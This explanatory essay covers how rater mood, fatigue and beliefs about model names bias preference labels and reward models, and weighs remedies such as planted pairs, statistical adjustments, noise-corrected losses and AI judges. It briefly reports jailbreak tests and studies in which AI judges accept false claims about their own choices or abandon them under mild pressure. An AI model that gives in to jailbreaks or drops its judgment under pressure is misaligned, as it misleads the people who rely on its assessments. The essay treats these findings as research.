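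Asking raters to compare two responses cancels any bias that would raise or lower both ratings equally, but it doesn't record how strongly they prefer one. A developer who needs that information can have the same rater score both responses in one sitting and train on the difference between the scores. Neither method removes a bias that favors one response over the other, such as a tired rater's preference for shorter replies.

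### Briefing raters and wording the question

Raters still have beliefs about what a system can do when model names are hidden. Dandekar and colleagues changed people's labels by showing them driving videos, so an accurate briefing on the system's abilities might improve labels. A briefing for a chatbot could state that the model gets about one in 20 dose calculations wrong. The developer would have to measure such error rates and update them for each new model, and a briefing would not reduce the effects of mood. Nobody has shown that accurate briefings lead to a better reward model when real people do the labelling.

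The closest evidence comes from Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, who taught people a game in which a vehicle crosses a grid, collects coins and tries to reach a destination. Participants then chose between two short routes at a time. The researchers tried to get them to judge the routes either by points scored or by the quality of the decisions, meaning how far each move fell short of the best one available. A route that picks up a coin while heading away from the destination can do well on points but badly on decision quality.

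They tried three methods:

- **Showing the relevant number beside each route.** This moved choices towards the intended standard in groups of about 40 people (p < 0.01 for both standards). It requires knowing the right answer already, so it has no direct equivalent for chatbot replies.
- **Training people to calculate the number themselves.** This also worked for both standards, with only ten people per group. When other trained participants moved on to a new game with different scoring, only the points standard carried over. Those trained on decision quality reported more trouble concentrating, and the researchers suspect that the training had tired them.
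- **Changing the question.** "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" moved choices slightly towards the points standard (p < 0.05), compared with "Which path do you prefer?" Asking which path showed better decision-making had no significant effect. These groups had nine people each.

In a version of the game with random teleports, a question designed to encourage a third standard moved people significantly towards judging by decision quality instead. People trained to count points followed that standard closely, but their labels produced a worse reward model than the untrained group's labels did when both models were trained on the assumption that people judge by points.

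A developer should test a new briefing or question on a small group before using it widely, and keep the training short. Mood probably affects answers to a narrow question, such as "Which reply contains fewer factual errors?", less than answers to "Which is better?" But answers to a narrow question also show less of what people value, and a developer who asks several has to decide how to weigh the answers.

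### Schedules and vendors

Microsoft's search judges gave higher scores the longer they worked without a break, which is some reason to limit session length. They were rating one item at a time, though, and nobody knows how much of that drift would remain if raters compared items instead. Shorter sessions also cut raters' earnings unless the developer pays for the breaks, and low pay could cause strain too.

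Mixing distressing prompts with ordinary ones has less certain benefits. Suppose ten raters share 100 distressing prompts a day. One rater could take all of them, or each could take ten. If strain grows in proportion to exposure, the average strain across the ten raters is the same either way. Spreading the prompts helps if heavy exposure does disproportionate damage. It makes things worse if a few such prompts disturb a rater nearly as much as a hundred would, because all ten raters then carry the disturbance into their ordinary work.

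The developer could instead give distressing prompts to willing, well-supported raters who do no other labelling that day. This would protect the labels on recipes and spreadsheets, but not those on distressing prompts, where Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk expect the bias to be strongest. Placing distressing prompts at random in the schedule has the advantage of letting the developer compare choices made just after them with choices made at other times.

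Spreading each prompt over several raters, days and vendors keeps one bad week at one vendor from affecting all the labels for a topic, though it doesn't reduce the average shift. It also makes it possible to compare vendors. If two vendors label the same pairs, a difference between them can't be due to the prompts, as it might be in NVIDIA's multilingual data. Detecting a three-percentage-point difference in how often they choose the warmer reply would take about 4,400 independent labels from each vendor. The comparison wouldn't reveal a bias that both vendors share.

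### Accountability and reminders

The one experiment that tested mood and accountability together does not support making raters answer for their reasoning as a protection against mood. Gerlt (2007), in *The Effect of Evaluator's Mood and Type of Accountability on Performance Appraisal*, used video clips to put 74 students in a good or bad mood and had them rate fictional teaching assistants. Some students expected to justify their ratings, some expected to account for the information they had used, and the rest expected neither. Gerlt predicted that justifying the ratings would remove the effect of mood.

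The students looked up about the same amount of information whatever they had been told. Those in a bad mood gave higher ratings overall (4.02 against 3.76, *d* of about 0.45), the opposite of the usual finding. The gap was widest among students accountable for the information they used. In that group, ratings of how well the assistants presented material averaged 4.05 for students in a bad mood and 3.22 for those in a good mood (p = 0.005).

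That comparison is weak evidence that accountability makes mood effects worse, because it rests on 21 people and ratings of the assistants' planning showed no such pattern. Requiring reasons also slows raters down, and the choice-blindness experiment showed that people can give reasons for choices they never made. Wu suggests having raters commit to their criteria before they choose. That would at least prevent them from picking criteria to fit the choice, but nobody has tested whether it reduces the influence of mood.

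One sentence at the start of a session, such as a question about the weather or the journey to work, can remind raters where their mood came from. Such reminders removed the effect of bad moods in the 1983 experiments, but the much larger replications found that mood had little effect on life satisfaction. If a reminder completely removed the effect of shared strain, the reward model's scores would improve by only 0.03 under the middle estimate. Some raters might also overcorrect for their mood.

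The original experiments made the source of the mood unusually easy to identify. Schwarz and Clore had participants relive an event vividly because this "deliberately stacked the deck" in favour of the rival theory that mood works through memory. A rater who is low after months of poor sleep and worry about money may have no single cause to set aside. Reminders about mood are easy enough to test, but a developer shouldn't rely on them.

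### Repeated pairs, planted pairs and mood ratings

Ghafouri and colleagues recommend building checks into the dataset by repeating items in different sessions, including equivalent items with different wording, and randomizing the order of items. Each repeated pair uses a label that could have gone to a new pair, but the developer learns which kinds of prompt produce unstable choices and can rewrite the question or give those labels less weight. Repeats don't reveal a steady influence, such as a rater's habit of taking "helpful" to mean "comforting".

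Planted pairs can reveal a steady influence if the developer chooses them well. Usually one reply in the pair is obviously wrong, which catches raters who aren't reading. A rater whose mood makes them favor reassuring replies more than usual will still pass, because the right answer is too clear. To detect that change, the developer needs pairs with one warm and one plain reply, where rested raters who couldn't see model names have already chosen each kind equally often.

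If the rate at which raters choose the warm reply in planted pairs rises from 50% to 53%, about 2,200 labels on those pairs give an 80% chance of detecting the change. If one pair in every 20 is planted, that requires about 44,000 labels in all. Planted pairs could therefore reveal a shift of this size across a large project or a whole vendor, but not in a single rater's work over an afternoon.

Asking raters to rate their mood takes a few seconds and supplies the information that preference datasets lack. The timing of the question matters because reading the responses can change a rater's mood. Suppose raters compare a warm reply and a cruel reply to someone who has just been bereaved. Reading the replies upsets 60% of the raters, and 90% of those raters choose the warm one. Of the 40% who stay calm, 60% choose the warm one. Overall, 78% of raters choose the warm reply.

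Incidental mood does not affect the ratings in this example, but a developer who asked about mood afterwards would find that upset raters favoured warmth. Adjusting every label to match what calm raters chose would remove the raters' justified reaction to cruelty, cutting the warm reply's share to 60% and its lead from 1.27 to 0.41 in score units.

The developer should ask about mood before the rater sees the prompt, preferably at the start of a session and again after breaks. Cheerful people may have different tastes from gloomy people, so the fairest comparison is between the same rater's ratings on good and bad days. The question may also remind raters of their mood and change its effect. Asking it in a random half of sessions would show whether it does.

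### Why more labels and majority votes don't help

Buying more labels makes the estimate of a shared bias more precise, as the earlier algebra showed, and majority voting can make the bias larger. Suppose two replies are equally good but a shared influence gives the warm one a 53% chance of winning each label. If the developer collects three independent labels and keeps the majority verdict, the warm reply wins

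0.53³ + 3 × 0.53² × 0.47 = 54.5%

of the time. With five labels it wins 55.6%, and with a very large panel it wins almost always. Voting strengthens real preferences in the same way, so a reply that deserves 70% of single labels wins 78% of three-person votes. It is a good remedy for random clicks and no remedy for a lean that raters share.

### Modelling raters and sessions

A developer who knows who gave each label, and when, can add that information to the Bradley-Terry model:

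log odds of choosing A = r(A) − r(B) + (t + u + c × m) × (w(A) − w(B))

As before, w is a response's warmth, m is the rater's reported mood and c is how strongly mood changes the rater's taste for warmth. The new terms are t, the rater's lasting taste for warmth compared with other raters, and u, any further change in that taste during one session. A rater's general severity is left out because it cancels in a comparison. After fitting the model, the developer keeps only r for training.

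Fitting a separate adjustment, u, to the reward for warmth in each session should work well for differences between sessions, provided that raters work on several days and prompts are assigned at random. It can't remove a bias that all sessions share. Raising u by 0.1 in every session and lowering the reward for each unit of warmth by 0.1 gives exactly the same predictions, so it's impossible to tell from the labels which version is right. Standard methods make u average zero, which leaves any shared bias in the reward.

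If raters' reported moods vary enough to estimate mood's effect, c, the developer can calculate what raters would have chosen in a neutral mood. But if nobody reported a neutral mood, that calculation extrapolates beyond the data. The model must also include a measure of every reply feature that mood might make raters value more or less. For example, a model that includes warmth but omits length will not account for a tired rater's preference for short replies.

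### Distributional preference learning

When nobody recorded the rater or the session, a developer can still use the modified reward model that Siththaranjan and colleagues built to detect hidden context. They call the method *distributional preference learning*. In one version, each response's range of scores is a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and the chance that a rater prefers A is

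P(A) = Φ((μ(A) − μ(B)) / sqrt(σ(A)² + σ(B)²))

and training adjusts the means and standard deviations until these chances fit the labels. A response gets a wide range if its results against other responses are less predictable than its average score would suggest. Siththaranjan and colleagues recommend that developers read such responses to work out what caused the disagreement.

They also suggest using the ranges cautiously, by rewarding a response for its score near the bottom of its range instead of its average. They tested this with *jailbreaks*, prompts designed to trick a model into giving harmful answers. An ordinary reward model trained on Anthropic's mixed labels for helpfulness and harmlessness preferred the harmful answer for 25% of the prompts. A cautious version that used the 1st percentile of the range preferred it for 13%. Its accuracy at predicting which answer people found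 more helpful fell only from 68% to 66%.

The same caution would be a crude remedy for mood. Suppose the scores of plain replies have a standard deviation of 1, and varying moods add an independent 0.3 for warm replies, giving them a standard deviation of about 1.04. The bottom 1% point lies 2.33 standard deviations below the mean, so warm replies lose about 0.10. The loss is the same whether the raters' moods had raised their scores, lowered them or averaged out. The method can't detect or correct a mood that all the raters share.

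### Noise-corrected losses

Another family of methods changes the penalty, or *loss*, used in training to allow for wrong labels. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the formula for one of them, robust DPO, a version of the method that trains a language model directly on preference labels. It assumes that each label has been reversed with a known probability ε:

corrected loss = ((1 − ε) × loss as labelled − ε × loss with the label reversed) / (1 − 2ε)

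On average, the formula treats a reply that won a share s of the labels as though it had won

(s − ε) / (1 − 2ε)

In the earlier example, reversing 10% of the labels cut a reply's share from 70% to 66%. The formula recovers the original share, since (0.66 − 0.10)/0.80 = 0.70. At ε = 0.5 the denominator is zero, so the original share can't be recovered.

If the error is instead a shared taste for warmth, a warm reply might get 53% of the labels against an equally good plain one. With ε still set at 10%, the formula raises that share to 53.75%. It strengthens the bias because it is designed to correct for random errors that weaken a real preference.

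*On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* (2025) allows error rates to differ depending on whether the first or second response in a pair is really better. It proves that this case is equivalent to one with equal error rates if the better response is equally likely to come first or second. This result covers raters who are biased towards the response on the left of the screen, though shuffling the responses achieves much the same thing. It doesn't cover raters who are biased towards warm responses, because changing a response's position doesn't change its warmth.

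A loss with separate error rates for warm and plain replies could correct that bias, but the developer would first need to know those rates. Estimating them would require labels from raters in a known neutral state, and a developer who had those labels could simply subtract the measured bias from the reward model's scores.

### Replacing raters with AI judges

Replacing human raters with AI judges removes the effects of fatigue and passing moods. AI judges can also label thousands of pairs for the price of a few human labels. But they may have learned biases from earlier human labels, and things other than the text strongly affect their judgments.

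Wu tested fifteen models from 2024 and 2025 on 200 pairs of responses each. After a model chose a response, Wu calmly told it that it had preferred the other one and asked it to explain why. Nine models almost always corrected this false claim, and the other six accepted it between 4% and 33% of the time. Much of this success came from rereading the reasons they had given for their choice. When the models had given only their choice, DeepSeek-R1's acceptance rate rose from 1.5% to 51.7%, although six models still detected nearly every false claim.

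In another condition, Wu described the model's choice correctly but put mild pressure on the model to change it. Among the thirteen models with a clean test, the median model gave up its choice 91% of the time. This is a serious warning about prompts that hint at the developer's favourite, and possibly about conversations in which a user pushes for one answer. The 91% figure isn't an error rate for ordinary AI labelling, in which nobody argues with the judge.

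Names affect AI judges too. In *Quantifying Label-Induced Bias in Large Language Model Self- and Cross-Evaluations*, Saraf, Rezvani Boroujeni and colleagues (2025) had ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude judge one another's blog posts, labelled with true or false model names. The name "Claude" raised scores and "Gemini" lowered them, whichever model had written the post. False names changed the share of votes by up to 50 percentage points.

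More recent models show smaller average effects. Popov (2026), in *Same Text, Different Filename*, had GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon score four human-written documents, and changed only the filename. Across 10,944 scores, a filename that credited an AI model changed the average by 0.1 to 0.2 points on a ten-point scale. GPT and Gemini gave those documents lower scores, and Claude gave them higher ones.

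The effects on some individual documents were larger than these averages. Claude scored a sample exam answer 0.75 points higher when the filename named Claude as the author than when it named a rival, but scored a book extract 0.56 points lower, so a developer couldn't fix the bias by subtracting a constant for each name. Asking the same judge again wouldn't help either, since Popov repeated every combination 152 times and the differences remained.

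Blinding seems to work for AI judges when the material doesn't reveal its source. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) had ten models each pick 20 story elements from a list of 200 and then rate the selections. All the models chose from the same ready-made sentences, so no model's writing style could show. Without labels, the judges didn't favour their own selections once the analysis adjusted for quality and excluded two judges whose ratings hardly varied (at least 81% fell on two adjacent scores). Selections labelled "your own" averaged about 4.9 out of 7, compared with 4.5 for those labelled "another language model", regardless of which model had made them.

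Using one AI judge instead of people also replaces many different biases with a single one that affects every label. Using several judges from different companies, with names hidden, reduces that risk but doesn't remove biases the judges share, such as the preference for text labeled as human-written that Haverals and Martin found across 14 models.

An AI judge may be more useful as a fixed reference than as a replacement for human raters. If the developer runs the same version of the judge on every pair, its biases stay constant while the raters' moods change. Suppose prompts are assigned at random, and in one month the raters start choosing warm replies more often than the judge does. The raters, their instructions or their circumstances must have changed, even if the judge evaluates warmth poorly.

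### The missing experiment

None of these controls can be properly assessed until someone measures the effect they are meant to remove. An experiment could do this by randomly assigning each rater a mood and a source description, and giving all raters the same pairs of responses.

Two language models, X and Y, would each write a warm and a plain reply to every prompt. Half the pairs would set X's warm reply against Y's plain one, and the other half would do the reverse, so that a preference for warmth wouldn't look like a preference for X. Rested raters would first judge the pairs in a pilot without seeing the models' names, and only pairs that split them about evenly would be used. The prompts would include both distressing and everyday subjects.

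The experimenters would put each rater in a good, neutral or bad mood with a task that seems unrelated to the labelling, such as writing about a happy event, an ordinary route or a sad event. Separately, they would show each rater true model names, swapped names or no names. Each rater should see only one of these versions, because seeing several would reveal the purpose. Crossing the three moods with the three naming versions gives nine combinations, and every label helps measure the effects of both mood and expectations.

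The experimenters should record mood on arrival as well as after the task. People's experiences don't begin when the data collection does, as Simonsohn noted about survey respondents on the blog Data Colada. A final mood rating is needed too. Among 26 of the students whom Gerlt asked again at the end, the happy and unhappy groups differed only in boredom and fear. An induced mood may last for no more than about 20 comparisons.

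The number of labels follows from a standard formula. For choices near an even split, an 80% chance of detecting a difference Δ between two arms at the usual 5% level requires

n per arm = 2 × 0.25 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / Δ² ≈ 3.92 / Δ²

The 0.25 is the variance of a single choice between two equally likely options, 1.96 sets the 5% significance level, and 0.84 sets the 80% chance of detecting a real difference. Detecting a difference of two percentage points takes about 9,800 labels per arm, and detecting five points takes about 1,570. An arm is all the raters in one mood, or all those who saw one kind of description.

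Those figures assume independent labels, but 20 labels from one person are correlated because they all reflect that person's lasting taste for warmth. The design effect is the factor by which this correlation multiplies the variance of the estimate. If people's usual chances of choosing the warm reply have a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, the correlation between one person's labels is 0.10²/0.25, or 0.04, and the design effect is 1 + 19 × 0.04 = 1.76. With a standard deviation of 20 points, the design effect is 4.04.

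| Difference to detect | Independent labels per arm | Labels per arm if tastes vary by 10 points | Labels per arm if tastes vary by 20 points |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 2 points | 9,800 | 17,300 (860 raters) | 39,600 (1,980 raters) |
| 5 points | 1,570 | 2,760 (140 raters) | 6,340 (320 raters) |

Having each rater label 20 pairs before the mood task would help most when raters' tastes vary widely. The experimenters could then compare each person's later choices with their earlier ones, which would reduce the number of raters needed from 1,980 to about 740.

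An experiment large enough to detect a two-point shift in choices would almost certainly detect an effect of mood at the middle estimate, a *d* of 0.15, which shifts choices by about four points. It would detect an effect at the low estimate of 0.05 only about half the time. Testing whether mood matters more when raters can see the names would take far more data. To detect a two-point difference in mood's effect, the experiment would need about 19,600 independent labels in each of the four combinations compared, six times as many as the main questions require.

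The last step is to train a reward model on each arm's labels, with the same starting model and settings, and have it score warm and plain replies to new prompts. A two-percentage-point shift in choices should change the average gap between warm and plain scores by about 0.08. Reward models also differ by chance, so the experimenters should train several per arm and compare them with models trained on random halves of the neutral arm. They should compare score gaps rather than accuracy, which barely changed in Wu's experiments even when a tenth of the labels were wrong.

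Making raters sad for an afternoon wouldn't reproduce the effects of months of strain, and deliberately straining people for that long would be unethical. A company that already employs the same people for content moderation and preference labelling could instead randomise the order of their shifts. Half would label preferences before moderating and half afterwards, and the groups would swap each week. Nobody would see more disturbing material than they do now.
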